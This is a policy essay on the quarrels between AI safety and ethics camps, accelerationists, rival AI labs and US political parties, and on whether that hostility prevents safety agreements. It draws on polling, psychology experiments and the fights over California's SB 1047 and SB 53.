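Accelerationism was a philosophical idea before it had much to do with AI labs. In the 1990s Nick Land and others at the University of Warwick argued for speeding up capitalism and technology instead of resisting them, and the critic Benjamin Noys later popularised the name. In late 2022 an anonymous account on X, BasedBeffJezos, helped launch "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. The name parodies effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has funded much of the work on AI safety.

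The founders of e/acc claimed that the laws of thermodynamics favour civilisations that capture ever more energy, and that AI is a necessary step towards such civilisations. The investor Marc Andreessen and others spread milder versions with little of the physics. According to Justen, fewer people now call themselves e/acc than in 2024, but the outlook survives among what he calls the Tech Right, the technology investors and executives who support Trump. Critics use "accelerationist" more loosely, sometimes for anyone who opposes a particular rule.

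"Doomer" has mostly been an insult. In the 2000s, people on internet forums used it for those who expected oil shortages to bring down civilisation, and from 2018 a popular meme used it for a cartoon of a despairing young man. By 2023, supporters of fast AI development were using it for people who feared that AI could cause human extinction. Sacks wrote in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives" had been wrong.

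"Doomer" is a poor description of many of the people it is applied to. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent, for example, thinks humanity will probably survive. The label is also used for both people who want to ban advanced AI and people who build it at Anthropic, although some of those who want a ban consider the builders reckless.

Politer labels cause offence too. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that "near-term" can make people who work on discrimination sound short-sighted, even though discrimination will not disappear soon. Using "safety" to refer only to extinction implies that a wrongful arrest caused by a faulty algorithm is not a safety failure. "Ethics" is also a poor name for one camp, because a duty to protect future generations is also ethical.

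### Safety against ethics after the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter that called for a six-month pause, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Some of the angriest criticism came from researchers who also wanted stricter control of AI companies. These researchers included Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, whose paper on the dangers of language models the letter had cited in its support. They objected that the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored the harm that companies were already doing.

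Bristow and colleagues collected the complaints each camp makes about the other. People in the ethics camp accuse the safety camp of assigning probabilities to disasters without evidence, of drawing its members from a narrow and privileged group, and of diverting money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Some trace the safety camp's ideas to eugenics. People in the safety camp complain that their critics dismiss the risk of uncontrollable AI with insults, such as calling the concern a fetish or a religion, instead of sound arguments. They also consider it unfair to reject a risk because of other beliefs held by the people who warn about it.

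Some of these complaints are about evidence, but many are about character. More research is unlikely to settle the complaints about character, because someone who believes the other side is acting in bad faith has little reason to read its papers.

Bristow and colleagues nevertheless argue that the debate does not divide into two camps. They list many questions on which people disagree, such as whether AI will soon do most valuable work, whether open-weight models are dangerous, and whether the companies' power is undemocratic. A person's answer to one of these questions does not reliably predict their answers to the others. Security specialists, open-source developers and people outside the rich countries often fit neither camp, and people on both the political left and right worry about uncontrollable AI.

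Members of both camps think that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, that competition makes this worse, and that governments should regulate. They have also supported some of the same proposals, including legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems.

This is good evidence that the stereotypes are too simple, but weaker evidence about how hostile people are. Bristow and colleagues rely heavily on press articles, blogs and social media posts, and they withheld some references because the subject was so sensitive. They did not survey researchers to find out how many hold mixed views. People can also agree about most policies and still detest each other, a situation known as "affective polarisation".

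Bristow and colleagues identify the chance of AI escaping human control as perhaps the deepest disagreement between safety researchers and ethics researchers, because it affects how urgent the problem seems and how strict the rules should be. Better evidence could narrow that disagreement, but not the difference in the two camps' values. Safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while ethics researchers tend to give priority to people who are already disadvantaged.

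Talk of extinction also creates distrust because it can benefit AI companies. It makes their products sound powerful, attracts investors and recruits, and can draw attention away from copyright or surveillance. The warning could still be correct. Some ethics researchers would find cooperation easier if the safety camp admitted that companies benefit from such warnings.

Bristow and colleagues give five pieces of advice:

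- Build institutions that deal with both kinds of harm, with separate teams for each, so that one concern does not have to defeat the other.
- Work together across disciplines and camps, for instance on joint policy proposals.
- Test disputed claims where possible, ideally in studies that opponents design together.
- Say so publicly when the other side is right. Bristow and colleagues call someone who does this a "surprising validator", and think it encourages others who privately agree.
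- Give the public a say through citizens' assemblies and similar methods.

In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants, some of whom read headlines about AI destroying humanity. The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This undermines the claim that fear of extinction distracts the public from present harms. The results don't show whether extinction research takes grants or regulators' time away from other work, which is the complaint that matters most to people whose projects need funding.

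Bristow and colleagues suggest in their extended abstract that the same lessons apply to the conflict between accelerationists and more cautious people. The lessons may apply less well there, because the ethics and safety camps both want regulation and disagree about its purpose, while many accelerationists do not want any.

### Labs against labs

Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in February 2024. He withdrew the case that June and filed a new one in federal court in August. He argued that OpenAI had abandoned its founding purpose of developing AI for the benefit of humanity in favour of profit. OpenAI replied that Musk himself had wanted it to become a for-profit company under his control, and that he was now trying to hold back a competitor to his own company, xAI.

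The argument between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon became personal. In February 2025 Musk led a group of investors who offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. Altman publicly offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion instead, and Musk called him a swindler. Two months later OpenAI countersued, accusing Musk of harassment.

The early 2026 quarrel between OpenAI and Anthropic began in January, when OpenAI said it would test advertisements in ChatGPT to help pay for free access. On 4 February Anthropic released commercials for the Super Bowl, the most-watched broadcast in American television. They showed people asking a chatbot-like adviser for help and getting a sales pitch in the middle of the answer. The slogan was that advertisements were coming to AI, but not to Anthropic's Claude.

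Altman admitted on X that Anthropic's four commercials had made him laugh, but called them "clearly dishonest". He said OpenAI, which had promised to keep advertisements separate from ChatGPT's answers, would never do what the commercials showed. He then went beyond the commercials and accused Anthropic of selling an expensive product to rich people and wanting to control how others use AI.

Later that month, Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The company had refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. Altman said in a television interview that he mostly trusted Anthropic and believed it cared about safety, weeks after calling it authoritarian. But OpenAI then reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, and Amodei attacked OpenAI's conduct in an internal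 memo that leaked to the press, though he apologised for its tone.

The statements of rival executives are an unreliable guide to how much they trust each other, because some of the hostility is marketing and some of it changes from week to week.

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, described his fear of the systems that labs were building. Sacks saw a lobbying tactic in what Clark considered an honest warning. Sacks was a government official at the time, so his accusation mattered in a different way from a competitor's.

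Sacks and Clark disagreed about policy, but Sacks's accusation was about Anthropic's motives. Such an accusation is hard to answer, because Sacks could treat almost anything Anthropic did to support regulation as further proof.

### Are leaders more divided than voters?

In AP-NORC's poll, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. The officials who wanted AI to advance as quickly as possible, and who helped get the May order cancelled, held a view with little public support, even among Republicans.

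Other polls have had similar results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that used random samples and found more negative than positive views in each. In one of them, by the Pew Research Center, 52 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. Roser also cites a September poll in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That total includes the 38 per cent who chose "very concerned", which is stronger evidence of worry because people can easily say they are "somewhat concerned" about a danger that a pollster has just described.

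Voters agree less about what to do. In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to rapid progress that would keep the country ahead of rivals such as China. But they were divided over who should oversee AI: 28 per cent chose the industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about half of adults considered promoting innovation highly important. Many people who think AI is moving too fast might therefore oppose a particular limit on it.

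Leaders rarely answer the same survey questions as voters, so their views are hard to compare. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators' offices in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support in both parties, even for some regulation, but this agreement narrowed as lobbying and stronger proposals increased. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators they contacted took part, so the survey may overstate legislators' interest in AI at the time.

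Republican leaders later split over state regulation of AI. In July 2025 Sacks and his allies tried to penalise states that regulated AI, but the Senate rejected the idea by 99 votes to 1. Bannon and the Republican senator Josh Hawley opposed the plan, as did Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren on the left. A second attempt in Congress failed that autumn. In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Bannon attacked the order.

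Leaders seem more divided than voters about how fast AI should develop, because a powerful group of leaders wants a pace that perhaps only 8 per cent of the public wants. But their division follows party lines less neatly than most American disputes do.

### Is the gap between the parties growing?

Pew has asked the same question since 2021, though it changed the wording slightly after the first survey. The figures for 2021 to 2025 come from Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) and Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025), and the 2026 figures come from Roser.

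| More concerned than excited about AI | Republicans | Democrats | More concerned party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 45% | 31% | Republicans, by about 14 points |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans, by 13 points |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats, by 1 point |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats, by 7 points |

Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans, the reverse of 2021. The gap between them has grown since 2025 but is still only about half as wide as it was then in 2021. Republicans became less worried between 2023 and 2025, when Trump returned to office and embraced AI. His influence might explain that drop, but not the whole trend, because Democrats' concern had already risen by 15 points under Joe Biden.

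Other questions show wider gaps. In late May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a 5-point gap. AP-NORC found a 22-point gap in late September. Between the two polls, lab leaders called for a slowdown and Trump dismissed their warnings, which may have led some Republicans to change their answers. But the polls used different samples and wording, so the increase may not be real. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a 24-point gap in September on a different question, whether the risks are very serious.

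Trust in regulators also differs by party. In March 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while Democrats trusted the European Union more than their own country. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes Democrats' greater doubt about the US government as a change from earlier surveys. Some of this difference probably reflects who is president and could reverse after an election.

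Public opinion of individual labs has not simply followed the president's. Republicans and Democrats differed by only 1 point on Anthropic in the Axios Harris Poll, although Trump had ordered the government to stop using its products. Neither party is widely trusted on AI. AP-NORC found that 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither.

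That leaves room for politicians to divide the public further. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Sophie Borwein and colleagues, which found that beliefs about AI's economic effects already tend to follow political divisions in North America. Jacobson and colleagues argue that a new issue becomes partisan partly when politicians attach it to a subject the parties already fight about. The AP-NORC results fit this argument. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers, but Democrats cared more about environmental harm and Republicans more about competing with China. A politician who presents a safety agreement as a way to keep humans in control would start with support from both parties, but could lose much of the support from one party by presenting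 it as an environmental measure or a way to beat China.

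## Does hostility make agreement less likely?

Hostility could block a safety agreement in at least four ways. The best tested is that a proposal can lose support because of who makes it, even when its wording stays the same. Voters may also turn against a policy once the other party backs it, distrust may push labs to rush when they would prefer to be careful, and talk of a race may make slowing down look like losing. Most of the evidence comes from outside AI, though, and rival labs have cooperated several times while quarrelling.

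### Offers from opponents

People may reject a compromise from an opponent even when they would have accepted the same terms from someone else, because they assume the opponent expects to gain and conclude that whatever helps the opponent must hurt their own side. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger described this in 1988 as reactive devaluation.

Stillinger, Ross and their colleagues asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan to cut both American and Soviet nuclear weapons drastically. When the researchers said the plan came from President Ronald Reagan, 90 per cent thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States. The share was 80 per cent when they credited unnamed policy analysts and 44 per cent when they credited the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Distrust of the opponent therefore made a much bigger difference (36 points) than loyalty to the president (10 points).

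Devaluation also occurs outside superpower conflicts. Stanford University students were asked about plans for the university to sell its investments in apartheid South Africa. They liked the plan the university chose somewhat less after the university announced it than when it was hypothetical.

Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, tested the idea in a far more bitter dispute. Israeli Jews judged a real Israeli peace plan less favourably when told that Palestinians had written it. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. Jewish hawks, but not doves, also considered a proposal from a dovish Israeli government bad for their own people and good for their adversaries. Staff or investors who already think the head of a lab is too accommodating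 could judge his proposals the same way.

It can be rational to devalue an opponent's offer. The pedestrians heard only an outline of the arms plan and could reasonably expect worse details from Gorbachev than from Reagan. But when both sides face the same disaster, a benefit to one side is much weaker evidence of harm to the other. A cut in weapons that made the Soviet Union safer from nuclear war also made Americans safer, and a rule that prevented an AI catastrophe would likewise protect both sides.

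Devaluation should mostly prevent agreements that offer one side only a small gain. If a lab's position is worth 3 without an agreement and 3.5 with one, undervaluing the agreement by a fifth makes it seem worth only 2.8, so the lab refuses. It would still accept an agreement worth 6, which would seem worth 4.8.

The evidence about AI leaders is mixed. David Sacks saw Jack Clark's warning about the systems labs were building as a lobbying tactic. But Sam Altman and Elon Musk both praised the standards body that Demis Hassabis, a direct competitor, proposed in July 2026. They could judge the details better than a pedestrian could judge an arms treaty, and each may have seen a commercial advantage in it. The 80 per cent support for the unnamed analysts' plan suggests that having someone outside the labs write the first draft would be an easy precaution for less popular proposals.

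### Policies from the other party

Voters react to party labels in much the same way. Once a party adopts a policy, the other party's voters see it as their opponents' and oppose it, partly because they expect everyone else on their side to oppose it too. Politicians on that side then risk losing their seats if they compromise.

Cohen published the classic experiment on how party support affects people's views of a policy in 2003, and Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman describe it in *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (2018). Liberal and conservative students read about either a generous or a strict welfare policy, and were told that 95 per cent of one party's members in the House of Representatives supported it and only 10 per cent of the other's. The students favoured the policy their own party supported, whether it was generous or strict.

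Van Boven and colleagues ran a larger test in 2014 with a national panel of 1,056 people. Each person read about one of two ways to put a price on carbon emissions. One was a cap on emissions with permits that companies could trade, an idea associated with Democrats. The other was a carbon tax offset by cuts in other taxes, which some conservatives favoured. The researchers randomly told people either that Democrats in the House had proposed the policy and Republicans opposed it, or the reverse. They measured support on a scale from −3 to +3:

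| | Democrats propose | Republicans propose |
|---|---|---|
| **Democratic respondents** | 1.45 | 0.85 |
| **Republican respondents** | −0.07 | 0.67 |

The parties' voters were 1.52 points apart when Democrats proposed the policy but only 0.18 apart when Republicans did. The party label had about the same effect on both policies. It also affected how many people agreed to email their representative in support of a proposal. Among Democrats, 43 per cent agreed when the proposal was Democratic and 30 per cent when it was Republican. Among Republicans, 30 per cent agreed when it was Republican and 22 per cent when it was Democratic.

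In the same survey, 86 per cent of participants said that a policy's content should influence them more than the parties' positions. Participants also overestimated how partisan other people were. They guessed that Democrats would be roughly neutral towards a Republican proposal (−0.05), but Democrats supported it (0.85).

Such beliefs can silence people who privately agree. Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman, said that in his first six years in Congress he knew only that Al Gore was worried about climate change, "and therefore I was against it". He later changed his mind, proposed a carbon tax and lost his party's primary in 2010. When he spoke about the climate at a Republican conference in Utah, nobody asked a question, but people told him privately that something had to be done.

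The experiment probably shows party labels at their strongest, because climate policy was already a partisan issue in 2014. Each label also combined one party's support with the other's opposition, so the results cannot show how voters would respond to a policy that both parties proposed.

Evidence about AI is more limited. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which Democratic and Republican officials disagreed more about AI policy than about AI's likely effects. This resembles the climate surveys, in which most Republicans believed in climate change but did not support the Democrats' remedies. The officials' disagreement over AI policy could also reflect sincere differences about how much governments should regulate, rather than the influence of party labels.

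Toscano and Stone (2026) came closer to testing this in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. They asked almost 6,200 Americans how a candidate's position on AI would affect their vote, randomly varying that position and the candidate's party. Support for making AI companies liable for harm to children made Republican candidates more appealing to Trump voters and Democratic candidates more appealing to Harris voters. The publisher, the Institute for Family Studies, has campaigned against attempts to block state AI laws, though the random assignment limits how far its views could distort the comparison.

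This suggests that regulating AI had not become one party's cause by January 2026. But Toscano and Stone did not tell voters that the other party opposed the law, and that information was what divided people in the climate experiment. Protecting children is also an unusually popular aim. A better test would describe a limit on the pace of AI development and randomly attribute it to Trump, leading Democrats or Anthropic. If the climate results carry over, a limit proposed by Republicans would have the best chance of winning over both parties, because Democrats are already more worried about AI.

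### From distrust to a race

In the assurance game, a lab rushes once hostility makes it less than 50 per cent confident that its rival will be careful. The rival notices and rushes too, and each lab takes the other's rushing as proof that its suspicion was right.

In a two-player race run by Fernández Domingos and Han, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so, across 2,888 choices. Players who chose it in the first round were also more likely to choose it later. The researchers then modelled which strategies would spread if players copied successful ones. When unsafe development carried a risk of up to 60 per cent, the best strategy was to begin unsafely and then respond to the opponent's moves. At up to 90 per cent, it was to begin safely and then respond. Players who would return an opponent's caution can therefore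 still start a race if neither is cautious first.

The players had no particular reason to dislike each other, so the experiment shows how people react to carelessness, not to an enemy. They also saw what their opponent had done, whereas labs often have to guess. Suppose two careful labs each copy what they believe the other did in the last quarter, and each has a 2 per cent chance per quarter of mistaking care for carelessness. One mistake is enough to start a cycle of retaliation, and the chance of at least one within ten quarters is 33 per cent. If hostility makes both labs more suspicious and raises each lab's chance of a mistake to 5 per cent per quarter, the chance of at least one rises to 64 per cent.

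Inspectors would interrupt this process by replacing guesses with reports, so distrust should do the most damage to agreements that nobody checks. But they would not reduce enmity, which race models define as how much a lab dreads its rival's success, because knowing more about the rival would not lessen that dread.

### When restraint looks like defeat

If AI development is a race with one winner, any delay helps the other side win, and anyone who proposes a delay seems to be working for that side. The rival hears the same talk of a race, expects no restraint and speeds up.

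In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued that talk of an AI race could be dangerous, as could the race itself. They worried that such talk could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They accepted that it partly reflected real events, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that might encourage cooperation.

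American leaders have since used the argument much as the two researchers feared. Lawfare quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning that if the United States paused to work on safety, Americans could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." It also quotes Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China by innovating faster instead of burdening developers with European-style rules.

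Companies make the same argument. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before release. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration on the AI Action Plan. The administration published the plan in July 2025, shortly before an AI conference in Shanghai, and wrote in its first line that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at the conference said this made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

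These examples show that opponents of regulation find race talk useful, but they don't show that it changes anyone's mind. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) reports an experiment on that question. Some Americans read a short article arguing that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning from Elon Musk that an AI arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, or a similar warning in which Stephen Hawking appealed to the good of humanity. A control group read nothing. Everyone then said whether the country should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China.

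The nationalist article and Hawking's appeal had little effect on people's answers, but the Musk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. The experiment could not measure the effect of race talk itself, because everyone, including the control group, had first read that analysts believed an arms race was beginning. It also took place several years before ChatGPT was released.

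More recent polls suggest that many Americans do not see restraint as defeat. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats considered it important for the United States to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, however, concludes that public opinion broadly fits the White House's view of AI as a race. These results can be reconciled, because people may want the United States to lead and still care more about safety.

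*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey experiment in seven countries, including the United States and China, in which participants generally preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. So if talk of an AI race makes agreement harder, it probably does so more by influencing leaders, or giving them an excuse not to agree, than by persuading voters.

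### Is the United States really racing China?

In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, argued in The Wire China that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. Most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close. Its leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The government mainly wanted businesses to adopt AI so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports. They wrote that the race to AGI was between American companies, which used the threat of China to justify it.

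Transformer reports that, as of 2026, China's new five-year plan mentions general AI only as something to explore, and that the government has not tried to gather the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state programme would require. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could come true if enough people act on it.

The United States has acted on a fictional race before. In the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in missiles. The United States was actually ahead, but Kennedy still greatly expanded its missile force as president.

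The usual reply is that the competition is real. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Chinese developers as "doggedly in pursuit" of American ones. Another Lowy Institute article argues that the advantage of reaching AGI first is so large that each government fears the other's success more than it fears an unsafe system. If so, the incentives would produce a race even if nobody called it one.

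Much of this disagreement disappears once the Chinese government and Chinese companies are considered separately. Moonshot's models show that Chinese companies are close enough behind that a long American pause would put the US lead at risk, but not that Beijing wants to be first to AGI. A government that mainly wants useful AI for factories and offices would give up little by accepting a limit on superintelligence, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim matters most for whether China would agree to one.

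The fact that labs are hurrying does not show that they benefit from it. *AI as a Trojan horse race*, a post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, compares them to chess champions who play each other fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. If the first company or country to build a dangerous system would suffer from it too, winning may be worth less than the competitors think. The belief that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage is also a poor reason to race, because a state that shared this belief and was behind would have a reason to attack before the leader finished.

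### Rivals who agreed anyway

In September 2026 Altman matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, seven months after calling the company authoritarian. Musk, who had spent two years suing OpenAI, joined him in supporting some kind of slowdown.

The agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic is good evidence that hostility need not prevent labs from agreeing, but it required very little trust. OpenAI could safely admit evaluators even if Anthropic broke its promise, and could send them away later. Distrust matters most when a lab that keeps its word would be badly hurt if its rival cheated, as in a six-month pause.

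Countries have made much riskier agreements with their enemies. In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles and missile defences, less than three weeks after American forces began mining the ports of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. In 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of nuclear missiles, and the Senate approved it 93 to 5. Each country could check the other's compliance by satellite under the 1972 agreements, and also by site visits under the 1987 treaty. A training run is harder to see than a missile silo, so AI labs could not count on the same reassurance without inspectors.

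Hostility between the United States and China has had less effect on AI governance research than on government coordination. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that the two governments are not coordinating on regulation, standards or enforcement, but that joint research on governing AI has continued and even grown despite the political freeze. In March 2026, for example, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University to compare the two countries' rules for frontier AI. Such research can continue while relations are bad because it commits neither government to anything.

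Good relations between labs have not been enough to produce agreements that require them to give something up. OpenAI and Anthropic worked together closely on the weaknesses they had found in encryption, but they did not announce a joint pause in that research.

### Cause, symptom or show?

Hostility and failed agreements can occur together for different reasons. Hostility may stop labs from making deals that would benefit them all. Labs may instead quarrel because their interests conflict, in which case the same conflict would block agreement even if everyone were polite. Or leaders may attack each other in public to win customers and votes while they negotiate normally in private. Each explanation makes different predictions:

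| If hostility is mainly | Then |
|---|---|
| A cause | The same terms should win more support under a neutral name, and agreements should follow when relations improve, even if interests stay the same |
| A symptom | Agreements should follow when interests change, even if relations stay bad |
| A show | Private messages should be friendlier than public ones, and talks should continue during public quarrels |

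The best evidence that hostility is a symptom rather than an obstacle to agreement comes from April 2026, when Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were sharing information with Google to catch companies that copied their models. The two labs had quarreled over the Super Bowl commercials only two months earlier, but they could cooperate on a common interest without becoming friends first.

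Some of the hostility is also for show. The talks about a standards body began in private, before any of the three labs admitted to them. But private documents can be harsher than public statements. Amodei attacked OpenAI in a memo to his own staff, and Ilya Sutskever's memo accusing Altman of lying became known only because of a lawsuit. Even hostility that is for show can become an obstacle if a leader's supporters believe it. A leader who has told them that a rival is dishonest will find it awkward to ask them to trust a deal with that rival, as Inglis found when he changed his position on the climate.

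Hostility can be both a cause and a result of competition between labs. Distrust of OpenAI helped create Anthropic, and competition then gave both companies new reasons for hostility.

A fairly cheap experiment could measure how much hostility by itself reduces support for an agreement. Researchers could show lab employees or legislators a draft agreement and randomly name OpenAI, Anthropic or a neutral institute as its author. Half the participants would see a vague version and half a very detailed one. If a rival's name reduced support only for the vague version, readers would probably be using the name to guess at missing terms. If it reduced support just as much for the detailed version, dislike would be the better explanation.

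Changes of leadership offer a rougher test, because a new chief executive can quickly alter the relationship between two labs while their businesses stay the same. OpenAI came close to such a test in November 2023, when its directors discussed a merger with Anthropic within days of dismissing Altman. This suggests personal relations had been part of the obstacle, but the dismissal had also thrown OpenAI into a crisis that made a merger more attractive. Altman returned before anyone could learn whether the two companies would have agreed.

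## Where have safety advocates and AI companies failed to cooperate?

One lab can hold back a model in exchange for another lab doing the same, but safety advocates have no models to hold back. They can instead offer a company public approval, help with a bill, or an end to a campaign or lawsuit. In return, a company can offer disclosure, outside tests or support for a law. Since 2024 the two sides have fought over California's AI laws, OpenAI's subpoenas, seats in Congress, a lawsuit to stop AI development, and Anthropic's reputation. Some of these fights could have been settled by a deal that both sides preferred to fighting, but others probably could not.

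### Two bills in California

In February 2024 state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. Three advocacy groups co-sponsored it, including Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit. They wanted developers to be legally responsible for preventing "critical harm", such as a biological attack that killed many people or a cyberattack that caused at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have required developers to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

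OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate such risks and that a state law could drive engineers out of California. Anthropic asked for changes instead. Wiener made many of them in August, when he dropped a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported the bill. Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car* reports that he saw transparency and liability as two of its main strengths.

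Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended public disclosure, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener used their recommendations in a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

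| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 FLOP, if training cost over $100 million | Above 10^26 FLOP; most duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Release | None if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No limit |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
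| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | Protection from retaliation |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation involving a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train. That is a hundred times the maximum under SB 53, but it would have applied only to violations that caused harm or an immediate threat of harm.

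Newsom's stated objection doesn't explain why he signed the second bill, SB 53, which also covers only very large models and uses the same computing threshold. The two bills differ much more in what they require of developers. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish safety plans and follow them, which many had already promised to do at Seoul. Even so, before the final vote Wiener had to remove a requirement for outside audits from 2030, which was in a July 2025 version. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it, but OpenAI did not.

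In 2024, advocates would surely have preferred a bill like SB 53 to no law at all. But the companies that opposed SB 1047 had a good chance of avoiding a law entirely, so it isn't clear they would have wanted a narrower bill. By the autumn of 2025, the companies' alternatives were worse. The US Senate had refused to penalise states that regulated AI, so more state laws were likely whatever happened in California. Most of the big labs had also written safety frameworks by then, which made a law requiring them easy to obey.

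Asking for the stronger bill first may not have been a mistake, even if it was less likely to pass. Suppose safety advocates valued SB 1047 at 10 and SB 53 at 4, or at 3 if SB 53 came a year later. If a veto would have ended their chances for good, starting with SB 1047 made sense only if it had more than a 40 per cent chance of becoming law. If they could return with SB 53 a year later, a 15 per cent chance was enough. The fight over SB 1047 also led to the expert report on which Wiener based SB 53, so the second bill might not have been available without the first.

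A federal law offers a better chance of a deal. Companies dislike having to follow different rules in different states, and advocates want rules stricter than California's, so a strong national law that replaced state laws could suit both. Anthropic drafted a federal bill in 2026, and the draft leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes it as stronger in some ways and weaker in others than an existing proposal, the Frontier Act. He thought it "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law. The two sides therefore disagreed about the terms of a deal that both might want. Advocates would have given up less if the bill had overridden only those state rules that it matched or exceeded.

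### Subpoenas to critics

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profit organisations, including Encode, the Midas Project, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk and said it wanted to know whether he was backing its critics. In October Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, revealed that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home while SB 53 was before the legislature. OpenAI had asked for his private messages about the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that questions about Encode's funding were fair because it had filed a brief supporting Musk's side of the case. Encode denied that Musk funded it and refused to hand over the messages. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, publicly wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

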